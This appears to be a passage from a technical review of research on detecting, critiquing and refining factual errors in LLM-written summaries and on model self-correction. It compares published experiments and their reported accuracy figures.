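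FaithLens also makes the distinction between detector and critic less clear, because it explains its verdicts. In a comparison of 120 explanations, human judges found its explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. But these ratings don't show whether an explanation names the error a linguist found. The training reward doesn't either, because an explanation could earn it just by stating the right verdict convincingly.

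*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) trains a 1-billion-parameter model to judge partial sentences, so that a generator can avoid an unsupported word instead of repairing it later. On summaries with naturally occurring errors, the model's F1 score for detecting unsupported fragments was 47.6%, against 33.3% for MiniCheck. On summaries that a model had deliberately edited, the scores were 78.1% and 72.9% respectively. MiniCheck's lower scores are unsurprising because it was trained on whole claims, but they suggest that a detector's results on finished sentences won't carry over to fragments.

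### Does the critic name the right error?

A critique can be wrong even when the sentence is faulty. To measure this, Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 the critic's feedback and the linguist's explanation for the same sentence. GPT-4 judged whether the two described the same error or different errors, or whether the critic had found no error. In the library summary, a critic matches the linguist's explanation if it says the estimate came from Councillor Ahmed, but not if it objects to the £40,000. The error-match rate is the share of faulty sentences for which the critic names the same error as the linguist.

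GPT-4's decisions are only moderately reliable. Two members of Wan's team sorted 50 critiques by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.80 macro-F1, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with GPT-4 averaged 0.61. A difference of a few points between two critics is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

When Wan and colleagues used human labels to select the sentences given to the critic, GPT-4o named the right error in 95.1% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98.5%. Choosing the better of two critiques raised the top score to 99.2%. When they used their best detector to select the sentences instead, critics named the right error in 67.1% to 69.5% of cases.

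The detector caused most of this drop. It appears to have missed about 29% of the faulty sentences, so those never reached the critic. For the other 71%, the results imply that strong critics named the right error 95–98% of the time.

The same experiment supports making critique a separate step even for strong models. The detectors' brief reasons matched the linguists' explanations only 52–57% of the time. The detectors missed some errors entirely, but they also named the wrong error in 7–9% of cases, compared with 1–3% for a dedicated critique call. The same two models did both jobs, so the improvement came from the extra step. Mixing models made no clear difference to the critiques. Choosing between two GPT-4o critiques scored 69.5%, and choosing between one from GPT-4o and one from Claude scored 68.9%.

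Wadhwa and colleagues found that a detector can help one critic and hinder another. The table shows the error-match rate on the interview summaries when the critic comments on every sentence and when it comments only on those that MiniCheck flags. They did not report the every-sentence rate for the Llama models without fine-tuning.

| Critic | Every sentence | Sentences flagged by MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
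| GPT-4 | 76% | 61% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 1% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 1% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B, no fine-tuning | – | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B, no fine-tuning | – | 10% |

GPT-4's score falls because MiniCheck misses errors that GPT-4 would have found alone. When MiniCheck screened the sentences first, four of the five critics made no comment on 36–38% of the faulty ones. The similarity of these figures suggests that MiniCheck missed a little over a third of the errors, which would make its detection rate about 64%. Wan and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy on the interviews at about 73%, so its false-alarm rate would be about 18%. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples, but both rates are close to the illustrative 0.7 and 0.2.

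Without a detector, the fine-tuned Llama critics answered "no error" for 99% of the faulty sentences. The increase from 1% to 58% with the full pipeline reflects both the detector and different training, since only the full pipeline's critics had trained exclusively on texts with errors. Fine-tuning barely helped Llama 3, which reached 56% without it, but it made a large difference to Llama 2.

Error match measures only recall, because it covers only the sentences that the linguists marked as faulty. A critic that also invented a problem in every correct sentence would get the same score. False alarms could therefore cancel GPT-4's apparent 15-point advantage without MiniCheck, and error match would not show it. For example, if 100 of 1,000 sentences contain errors and the refiner fixes 90% of the errors that the critic names, naming 15 more errors leads to 13.5 more repairs. But if the refiner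 also damages 10% of the correct sentences that the critic complains about, a false-alarm rate 15 points higher than that of the pipeline with MiniCheck would damage 13.5 more correct sentences.

### Do refiners follow the critique?

Wadhwa and colleagues read 50 revised interview summaries from each of three refiners and checked whether the refiner had changed the faulty words in line with the critique. On average, GPT-4 followed 92% of the critique's comments, the fine-tuned Llama 3 96% and the fine-tuned Llama 2 69%. With 50 summaries each, the difference between GPT-4 and Llama 3 could easily be due to chance. Refiners also get full credit on this measure for following a critique that is wrong.

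Multiplying these figures by the error-match rates suggests that the GPT-4 and Llama 3 pipelines each repair roughly 56% of faulty sentences, and the Llama 2 pipeline roughly 40%. This assumes that refiners follow correct critiques as often as they follow critiques in general. By this estimate, most of the errors that the GPT-4 and Llama 3 pipelines leave unrepaired are ones MiniCheck missed, so a better detector would help them more than a better refiner.

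A refiner might also fix some errors without any critique. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measures this for a broader range of responses, including 2,000 with deliberately introduced faults. A large model fixed the problem in 95.6% of these with feedback and 86.3% without it. A small model relied much more on the feedback, with rates of 77.9% and 42.7%. If the same is true of summaries, GPT-4 might have made many of its edits without the critic.

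Models are much less responsive to feedback that leaves them to work out the answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on nine tasks in maths, science and general knowledge. When a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer, and a full worked solution where one existed, but was not allowed to reveal the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and feedback in view. It retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its accuracy could not fall.

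Jiang and colleagues compared each model with a target, the accuracy it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. Scores usually rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off below the target. Even the best models finished 15–25% short on AIME, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The two Claude models became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no model exceeded 20% when the same task used the unfamiliar rules of base-16 arithmetic.

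Better feedback did help. Llama 4 Maverick solved about 47% of the AIME problems when it was told only that its answer was wrong, and 73% when GPT-4.1 mini explained why. But most of the strongest model's remaining errors came from failing to act on clear, accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options after being told that their answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues found no evidence that overconfidence or familiarity with the topic explained this. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a second refiner might succeed where the first one fails.

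The gap between these results and the 92–96% uptake for summaries probably comes from what the critique contains. A fine-grained critique supplies the correction, so a refiner given "replace Councillor Price with Councillor Ahmed" only has to make the edit. Jiang and colleagues withheld the answer, so the model had to work it out. Some errors in summaries could present the same difficulty. If a critique flags the council's funding gap as wrong without giving the right figure, the refiner has to subtract £25,000 from £40,000 itself.

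## Experiments on models that correct their own work

Most of the critics in the last section judged summaries written by other models. A developer could instead ask the generator to check its own draft, so a separate critic has to do better than that. The main tests of self-correction used maths, general knowledge, code and translation. Their relevance to summaries has to be partly inferred, and some results apply better than others.

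### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model, with the same weights throughout, to draft, critique and refine. The model writes a draft, then receives it back with a request for feedback. Examples in the prompt show feedback that identifies phrases to change and explains how to change them. The model then rewrites the draft with its earlier drafts and feedback in its prompt. The loop ends after four rounds, or sooner if the feedback calls for no more changes.

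Madaan and colleagues found that having models refine their own outputs raised performance by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. With refinement, GPT-4 sped up 36.0% of slow programs, compared with 27.3% without it. In dialogue, GPT-4, judging its own replies, preferred the refined ones 74.6% of the time. But the researchers also compared dialogue replies blind themselves, and they preferred the refined ones by 47.6% to 19.7%, with the rest tied.

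Maths was the exception, with accuracy on GSM8K rising by at most 0.2 points for each of the three models. ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the problems at the first attempt, but 94% of its feedback amounted to "everything looks good". It therefore questioned at most 6% of its solutions when about 25% were wrong, so it detected at most 24% of its wrong solutions. With an outside check to identify wrong answers, the models gained between 0.7 and 4.8 points.

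Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed revisions of maths and code. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and pointed to the wrong place in 33%. The refiner mishandled good feedback in only 6%, or about two cases. This fits the evidence from summaries, where refiners usually followed the critique.

A separate critique step can help even when the same model writes the feedback, but how much it helps depends on the task. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The scores for speeding up code were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

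Factual consistency probably falls somewhere between these tasks. A wrong name in a summary, like a maths error, can appear in a sentence that reads well. But the model can check the summary against the source document, and it has no similar reference for a maths solution.

### Gains that depended on an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined earlier reports that self-correction improved reasoning. Some of those experiments had used oracle feedback, in which a program checked each answer against the known correct one and stopped the loop if it was right. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with and without this feedback. The table shows accuracy before self-correction and after up to two rounds of it.

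| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. HotpotQA questions require several facts, which the models had to recall from memory.

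The answer key reduces the damage rate to zero because the model never changes a right answer. On multiple-choice tests, it also rules out wrong options. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so guessing at random among the untried ones would correct half the wrong answers in two rounds. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached.

The prompt may explain some of the losses without an answer key. Telling GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer could have encouraged it to invent some. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wording on two other models. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. Llama 2's score fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round with the same prompt, and to 43.5% with a prompt that asked for "any serious problems". The wording changed the size of the loss,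 but none of the prompts improved the score.

For summaries, the equivalent of an answer key is a set of human labels marking the faulty sentences. The critics that Wan and colleagues tested did much better on sentences chosen using these labels than on sentences chosen by a detector.

Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that self-correction may work for style or safety, where a model can often judge its own output accurately.

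### What makes a comparison fair

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies several sources of misleading results in research up to May 2024, including answer keys and weak first prompts. For example, one Self-Refine task asked for a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear. The feedback prompt then asked about missing concepts, and ChatGPT's score rose from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

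The same thing could happen with summaries. If the generator's prompt only asks for a summary and the critic's prompt lists seven kinds of error, any improvement may come from the list rather than the critique. A fair test would give the generator the list too.

Unequal information can also distort a comparison. *RARR* searches the web only at the correction stage, so its refiner has facts that the generator lacked and could have used. Summarisation mostly avoids this problem because the document is available from the start. It is less clear whether a trained detector such as MiniCheck makes a comparison unfair. It benefits from thousands of labelled examples that the generator never saw, but a developer who can't retrain the generator has no easy way to use them in the first draft.

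By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct their own answers on general tasks. They made an exception for tasks where the answer splits into parts that the model can check separately, such as a list. Summaries may be one of the more favourable cases because they split into sentences. The survey's table of representative studies can't show whether prompting alone works for summaries, because both summarisation systems in it used specially trained critics, one trained on human assessments and the other through reinforcement learning.

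### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error finding and error correction separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. People without special expertise did the marking for four of the five kinds, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, found the right step or correctly reported no error in 52.9% of solutions. PaLM 2 scored at most 24.7% on its own work.

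Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the location of the first error without saying what was wrong. PaLM 2 rewrote that step up to eight times, stopping when a version differed from the original, and then completed the solution from there. In the table, break-even accuracy is the limit *L* from the two-state model, calculated from the measured repair and damage rates. The last column gives the same limit when PaLM 2 restarted from a random step.

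| Task | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy | Break-even, random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.1% | 68% | 43% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 87% | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 76% | 62% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 100% | 54% |
| Closing brackets in order | 18.1% | 6.8% | 73% | 24% |

Using the true error location raised the limit on every task, so a second try alone does not explain PaLM 2's improvement. The damage rates are rough, though, because most tasks had only 45 solutions with right answers, so a rate of 6.7% represents three solutions.

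Tyen and colleagues simulated detectors of different accuracy and found that, on most tasks, the repair rate exceeded the damage rate once the detector was right 60–70% of the time. That accuracy is enough for a net improvement only if the generator is right at most half the time. Most summary sentences are sound before revision, so summaries need a more accurate detector.

Tyen and colleagues also trained a small version of PaLM 2 as a detector and tested it on puzzles of a kind it had not seen in training. Its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, well short of the threshold, but it beat the full-size model on four of the five tasks. This is weaker support for a separate detector than it seems, because the comparison used only one of the three prompts they tried with the full-size model. Against the best of the three, the small detector did better on three tasks and worse on two.

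A detector can miss errors even when it has a reliable text to compare against. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models can locate the error in a student's solution when they are also shown a correct one, and reported that they could not. Summaries may be easier to check, because a sound summary sentence always has support somewhere in the document, while a student's solution can be right even if it takes a different route from the reference solution.

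A model that detects errors well may still explain them poorly. In *CRITICTOOL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested models on faulty calls to software tools. Claude 3.5 scored 81.6% for detecting errors and 55.7% for classifying them, while GPT-4o scored 78.7% and 69.7%. If summaries follow the same pattern, a developer might do best using one model to detect errors and another to critique them.

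### Overrating one's own revisions

A model that corrects itself also has to judge whether the new version is better. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how much models overrate their own work:

bias = average of (the model's score − the true score)

In the main experiment, models translated text from four languages, including Yoruba, into English and revised their translations for ten rounds. Each model scored its own translations from −25 to 0 by listing the errors, and kept a revision only if it scored higher than the previous version. On the Yoruba translations, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 points to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations did not measurably improve, although this finding rests on one graduate student's ratings of 50 examples.

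One of the Yoruba sentences was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 reversed the meaning, writing "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two rounds of revision changed little except the wording. The human scores for the three versions were −11, −12 and −11, but GPT-4 gave them −11, −10 and 0.

Some of the growing bias comes from the rule for accepting revisions. If a model's scores contain random error, keeping only the revisions with higher scores will favour those scored too high by chance, and the average score will rise even if quality stays the same. The measure also doesn't prove that models prefer their own writing, because it compares their scores with the translations' true quality and not with the scores they would give another model's translation. Whatever the cause of the bias, a model's own score is a poor guide to when it should stop revising.

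In translation, as in summarisation, the model can see the source text and many outputs are acceptable. But GPT-4 may not have understood the Yoruba text, and rereading would not fix that. It is less likely to misread an English interview. Xu and colleagues also found less bias in larger models and when the feedback came from an accurate outside source. The finding about feedback favours a separate critic only if that critic is accurate.

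*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot", in which models miss errors in their own text that they correct in text from elsewhere. If this also applies to summaries, presenting the draft as someone else's work might help without switching models. Song tried something similar with fresh-session reviews, but found no significant gain over a single review in the original session.

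### More positive results in CorrectBench

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that some methods do improve accuracy without outside help. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, compares correction methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each. The next table gives the average accuracy of the models' first answers and the change in percentage points for four methods. RCI asks a model to criticise its answer and improve it. CoVe has the model write and answer questions that check its draft. The paper tests Reflexion, which has the model write notes on what went wrong, both with and without outside tools.

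| Task | First answer | Self-Refine | CoVe | RCI | Reflexion, no tools | Reflexion, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | +4.7 | +2.3 | −1.1 | −11.2 | +7.2 |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0% | +1.1 | −1.4 | −3.7 | −16.1 | +2.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 18.6% | +22.1 | +18.9 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +8.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | +5.3 | +5.8 | +0.5 | −18.8 | +3.4 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 61.2% | +8.2 | +9.9 | +5.9 | −12.9 | +7.0 |
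| MATH (harder maths) | 75.1% | +6.7 | +4.2 | −0.2 | −10.1 | +6.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 72.7% | – | +4.3 | −5.3 | – | – |

In Tie and colleagues' tests, Self-Refine gained 5.3 points on GSM8K, where Madaan and colleagues had found almost no gain. The choice of method clearly matters, since on the same problems RCI made little difference and Reflexion without tools made results much worse. Tie and colleagues suggest that Reflexion did badly because its design relies on outside information. With tools, it improved results on all six tasks where they tested it. When a model checks a summary, the source document might provide similar outside information.

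The largest gains, on GPQA, are hard to trust. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but the first answers averaged 18.6%. This suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how the program read the answers, and a second prompt could fix either without any real self-correction. The other gains are all below ten points. With about 100 questions per task, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance, although averaging over several models makes the figures somewhat more stable.

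DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues classed as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most tasks. They suggest this is because the model already corrects itself while producing its first answer.

### Models that check themselves while thinking

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and often question or revise it along the way. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this lets them recover from mistakes by planting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's reasoning and letting the model continue.

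Three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of GSM8K problems. In another 55–78%, the correction was hidden, meaning that the reasoning reached a wrong result but the final answer was right. In one case the reasoning ended at $20 and the answer was $18. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of a harder set. The hidden corrections persisted when Phan and colleagues used new problems and when they hid the question, which is evidence against the models having memorised the answers or solved the problems again from scratch.

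The models rarely recovered from their own errors in this way. Without a planted error, the smallest R1 model's reasoning reached a wrong result on 17.5% of GSM8K problems. The model still gave the right final answer in about one in nine of those cases (1.9% of all problems), and the other models did no better. These figures exclude errors that a model corrected before its reasoning ended, so they understate overall self-correction.

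The contrast is still a reason to distrust tests with planted errors. A model that would never write 3 + 4 = 6 can easily detect that error when it is planted. Its natural errors, however, come from the same weights that have to detect them, so the problem of shared errors applies. Song's review experiments also used planted errors, so they may make self-review look better than it would be on natural ones.

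Phan and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' activations that distinguished hidden corrections from ordinary answers. Strengthening it made the models better at identifying mistakes, and suppressing it made them worse. A developer with access to the weights might be able to improve self-checking this way without adding a second model, although a more critical model could also raise more false alarms.

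A reasoning model can compare each claim with the document before it writes the summary. If this works, a later critic will have fewer errors to find, and those left will tend to be ones the model has trouble seeing. A later round of revision would then have to do less damage to improve the summary overall, whether the critic was the same model or a different one.

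## Experiments that add and remove steps in summarisation

The self-correction tests mostly compare a first answer with a revised one, so a gain or loss could come from detection, critique or refinement. Two experiments on summaries separate the effects of these steps by adding and removing them. Wadhwa and colleagues varied how much help the same kind of refiner got with each summary. Wan and colleagues did this with newer models, then assigned the steps to models from two developers.

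### Four arrangements on two test sets

Wadhwa and colleagues used 267 of the interview summaries in *TofuEval*, which average 52 words. They added 272 summaries from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that includes requests to summarise a text. The UltraChat summaries average 227 words, nearly half the length of their sources.

Every arrangement with a detector used MiniCheck. GPT-4, Llama 3 8B or Llama 2 7B wrote the critiques and revisions. The researchers fine-tuned the two Llama models for each arrangement and used GPT-4 without further training.

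They scored the revisions in three main ways. AlignScore rated each summary from 0 to 1 before and after revision. GPT-4 rated the two versions from 1 to 5 in separate calls. GPT-4 also scored the two versions together, presented in random order. A revision wins this direct comparison if it scores higher than the original and loses if it scores lower. The table gives the results for *TofuEval*. The last column shows how many summaries the refiner changed.

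| Model | Arrangement | Change in AlignScore | Change in GPT-4 rating | Wins | Losses | Summaries altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | Refine only | +0.05 | +0.20 | 11% | 1% | 17% |
| | Critique and refine | +0.01 | +0.04 | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| | Detect and refine | +0.05 | +0.19 | 9% | 1% | 25% |
| | Detect, critique and refine | +0.08 | +0.33 | 17% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | Refine only | +0.01 | 0.00 | 1% | 0% | 5% |
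| | Critique and refine | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| | Detect and refine | +0.04 | +0.22 | 7% | 1% | 35% |
| | Detect, critique and refine | +0.09 | +0.15 | 13% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | Refine only | +0.03 | +0.22 | 13% | 0% | 34% |
| | Critique and refine | +0.10 | +0.49 | 25% | 1% | 92% |
| | Detect and refine | +0.11 | +0.47 | 19% | 0% | 51% |
| | Detect, critique and refine | +0.10 | +0.53 | 21% | 2% | 49% |

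With Llama 3, the full pipeline beat each simpler arrangement on all three measures, and every difference was statistically significant. With Llama 2, it had the most wins and raised AlignScore the most, but the detect-and-refine arrangement raised GPT-4's rating more.

With GPT-4, adding either a detector or a critic roughly doubled the improvement in the rating, and adding both improved it only slightly more. The full pipeline was significantly better than refining alone but not significantly better than either two-step version. The gap between 25% and 21% of wins is about 11 summaries.

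Part of the detector's contribution to GPT-4's results may come from the change in prompt. When GPT-4 refined without the detector, the prompt allowed it to copy the summary unchanged, and it did so for 66% of summaries. The detect-and-refine prompt doesn't offer this option, and GPT-4 altered about half the summaries, up from a third. Telling GPT-4 that an error exists may have made it search more thoroughly.

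GPT-4's scores also left little room for the arrangements to differ. It rated the original summaries about 4.5 out of 5 on average, and the revised ones between 4.94 and 4.97 in all three arrangements with more than one step. Its average for the same originals varied from 4.44 to 4.48 between those runs, so a difference of a few hundredths in the gain isn't meaningful.

With GPT-4, the full pipeline's clearest advantage is that it altered fewer summaries. Critique and refine altered 92% of them, although 56.6% were correct according to the description of the test set, so it must have altered at least 86% of the correct ones. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it includes an instruction to edit the summary but none for cases where every comment is "no error". GPT-4 seldom scored these revisions lower than the originals, so most of the unnecessary edits probably didn't reduce consistency.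 But a developer who wants to preserve good summaries would still prefer the full pipeline, which won almost as often and altered about half as many.

### Longer summaries

The UltraChat results are less favourable to the full pipeline. The table shows the change in GPT-4's rating and the share of wins.

| Arrangement | Llama 3 rating | Llama 3 wins | Llama 2 rating | Llama 2 wins | GPT-4 rating | GPT-4 wins |
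|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine only | +0.08 | 6% | +0.03 | 0% | +0.08 | 6% |
| Critique and refine | +0.02 | 0% | +0.02 | 0% | +0.28 | 21% |
| Detect and refine | +0.08 | 3% | +0.01 | 2% | +0.27 | 19% |
| Detect, critique and refine | +0.04 | 14% | −0.10 | 7% | +0.21 | 18% |

With Llama 2, the full pipeline lowered the rating by 0.10 and lost 9% of the direct comparisons while winning 7%. The simpler arrangements avoided this mainly because they changed very little. Refining alone altered 1% of the summaries, compared with 76% for the full pipeline. A weak critic and refiner can apparently do more harm when a detector passes them many summaries.

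With Llama 3, the full pipeline won 14% of direct comparisons and lost 4%, while the alternatives won 6%. Ratings rose less with the full pipeline than with refining alone, but the original summaries' average rating varied by up to 0.05 between the Llama 3 runs. These small rating changes therefore can't rank the arrangements, and the direct comparisons are more informative.

With GPT-4, critique and refine did best on both measures, while the full pipeline came third. The detector, MiniCheck, may be lowering the full pipeline's scores, because it has more chances to miss an error in a long summary. However, UltraChat has no human labels, so no one knows how many errors MiniCheck missed there.

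### Baselines that learned to do nothing

The largest gap in the *TofuEval* results, 17% of wins against 1%, is weak evidence about whether a detector is needed, because it compares a working pipeline with a critic that had learned to answer "no error" almost every time. The critic learned this because half of its training sentences were sound and all had that same short phrase as the correct output, while each faulty sentence needed its own explanation.

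The refine-only models had a similar problem. Their training examples included correct summaries to copy, and they learned to copy most summaries. Llama 3 returned 83% of the *TofuEval* summaries unchanged, and Llama 2 returned 95%. The researchers report this in an appendix and leave a solution to later work.

A developer might avoid the problem by training on fewer error-free examples, giving faulty ones more weight, or making the critic explain its reasoning before its verdict. Until someone tries these changes, the result shows only that one way of training a combined detector and critic fails. That is still a practical reason to separate the two. Wadhwa and colleagues' conference poster lists easier training of accurate critics as one of the method's main benefits.

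The paper doesn't test critique and refine with Llama models that have had no extra training, which would be the obvious control because those models could not have learned this habit. It tests these models only in the full pipeline, where Llama 3 won 16% of the *TofuEval* comparisons, close to the 17% for the fine-tuned version. The extra training therefore explains little of the full pipeline's success with Llama 3, although it does explain much of the baselines' failure.

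Comparing detect and refine with the full pipeline is fairer, because both use MiniCheck and both train the refiner only on faulty summaries. Adding the critic raised Llama 3's wins from 9% to 17% and Llama 2's from 7% to 13%. For Llama 3, the whole increase came from editing more often. MiniCheck flagged about half the summaries, and without a critique the refiner left about half of those unchanged. Of the summaries it changed, 36% were wins, compared with 34% when it had a critique. The critique seems to have helped Llama 3 mostly by giving it something specific to change.

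### Measures that share models with the pipeline

GPT-4 both wrote the Llama models' training examples and judged their revisions. If GPT-4 tends to mark a certain kind of correct sentence as an error, the trained critics will flag such sentences too, and GPT-4 will favour the revisions. This should matter less for the results where GPT-4 fills every role, because all four arrangements then have the same bias.

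For both Llama models on both datasets, the full pipeline also scores highest on AlignScore, which has no connection to GPT-4. The ranking for small models therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement, although AlignScore is only moderately accurate.

Using MiniCheck to measure the result creates a more serious conflict, because it also chooses the sentences to revise. Wadhwa and colleagues used the increase in summaries passing MiniCheck after revision only to compare the two arrangements that include MiniCheck. With GPT-4 on UltraChat, the pass rate rose by 5.5 percentage points for detect and refine and by 22.8 points for the full pipeline. Yet GPT-4's ratings and direct comparisons slightly favoured detect and refine.

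The likely reason is that the full pipeline targets the sentences MiniCheck flagged. Suppose MiniCheck gives a correct sentence 0.45 because of an unusual phrase. The critic finds some fault, the refiner rewords the sentence, and MiniCheck now gives it 0.55. The pass rate goes up, but the edit fixed no error. A refiner without a critique may fix a real error in another sentence and leave this one alone, which would not raise the pass rate if the summary still fails.

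Even on this generous measure, the fine-tuned Llama 3 version altered about half the *TofuEval* summaries but raised the pass rate by only 22 points, so more than half of the flagged summaries still failed afterwards. The pipeline runs once and doesn't check the revision.

The researchers read samples of the revised summaries, but only to classify the edits and check whether the refiner had followed the critique. No one outside the experiment rated the summaries, and the researchers did not measure whether readers found them more accurate than the originals.

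### False alarms and unnecessary edits

On *TofuEval*, which has human labels, only 54% of the sentences that MiniCheck flagged contained errors, so almost half of the critiques in the full pipeline were about sentences with no error.

False alarms do less harm here than their number suggests. Of every 100 flagged sentences, 54 are faulty and 46 are sound. Based on the rates at which GPT-4 named the right error and followed a critique, it would repair about 47 of the faulty ones, so the number of faulty sentences would not rise even if the refiner spoiled every sound one. For Llama 2, the same calculation gives 34 repairs, so the number would rise only if the refiner spoiled more than about 73% of the sound sentences. These figures help to explain why the pipeline had so few losses on the interview summaries, but they don't cover UltraChat.

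GPT-4 also seems to have rejected some false alarms, although it was not prompted to. It suggested no change in 20% of the 50 critiques that the researchers examined, compared with 2% for the fine-tuned Llama 3 critic and 4% for the Llama 2 one. Both Llama critics had trained only on texts with errors, so little in their training would have taught them to disagree with the detector.

Some edits follow a critique without removing the error. One summary described a postal worker's anthrax exposure as "one of over 40 cases nationwide". The Llama 3 critic flagged that the source gave no national figure, but then suggested the replacement "over 40 cases nationwide". The refiner applied the suggestion, so the figure stayed. Another summary said that the US was closing a Russian consulate in Washington, a location that the source did not give. The Llama 2 critic proposed changing the location to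 Saint Petersburg, which would be wrong because that city is in Russia.

The refiners also changed much of the text, despite instructions to make as few changes as possible. When GPT-4 altered a *TofuEval* summary, it inserted, deleted or replaced an average of 33 words in a text of 53. Llama 3 changed 22 and Llama 2 changed 44. On UltraChat, GPT-4 shortened the summaries it altered by 14% and Llama 3 by 15%. Some of these cuts presumably removed unsupported claims, but the scores measure only consistency, so they don't fall when a refiner removes correct information along with the errors.

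### The same steps with newer models

Wan and colleagues removed one of these problems by using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as detectors and keeping MiniCheck for scoring. They tested revisions of summaries from UltraChat and from their test split of *TofuEval*, which had 120 interview summaries and 120 council meeting summaries.

The table shows the average MiniCheck score, out of 100, of the sentences in the summaries. Where two models share a step, they debate or choose between drafts. The last row is the combination the researchers recommend.

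| Detector | Critic | Refiner | Interviews | Council meetings | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | – | – | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| – | – | GPT-4o | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Claude | – | GPT-4o | 77.4 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| – | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude | Claude | GPT-4o | 78.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 |
| – | Two copies of Claude | Two copies of GPT-4o | 81.7 | 86.7 | 80.8 |
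| GPT-4o and Claude | Two copies of Claude | Two copies of GPT-4o | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

Refining alone lowered the score on two of the three datasets, most of all on the one whose original summaries scored highest. It raised the score on the dataset whose originals scored lowest. The two-state model predicts this pattern, because better summaries contain more correct sentences that refining can spoil, but three datasets are too few to confirm it. GPT-4's ratings didn't fall on any dataset, so the drops may partly reflect how MiniCheck scores summaries.

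Adding a critique made the biggest difference. With GPT-4o as both critic and refiner, scores were 1.3 points higher on the interviews, 8.2 on the meetings and 4.2 on UltraChat than with refining alone. Since the same model did both jobs, this gain came from splitting the work into two steps.

Also using GPT-4o as a detector raised the scores by another 0.3, 1.5 and 0.5 points. GPT-4's ratings, however, fell from 4.5 to 4.4 on the interviews and from 4.3 to 4.1 on UltraChat, and rose only from 3.9 to 4.0 on the meetings. The detector helped more when there was no critic. On the meetings, screening with Claude brought the score for refining back up from 76.9 to 81.9, probably by keeping the refiner from rewriting correct text. A good critic also prevents some of these rewrites when it finds nothing to object to, which would explain why adding a detector to a critic helps so little.

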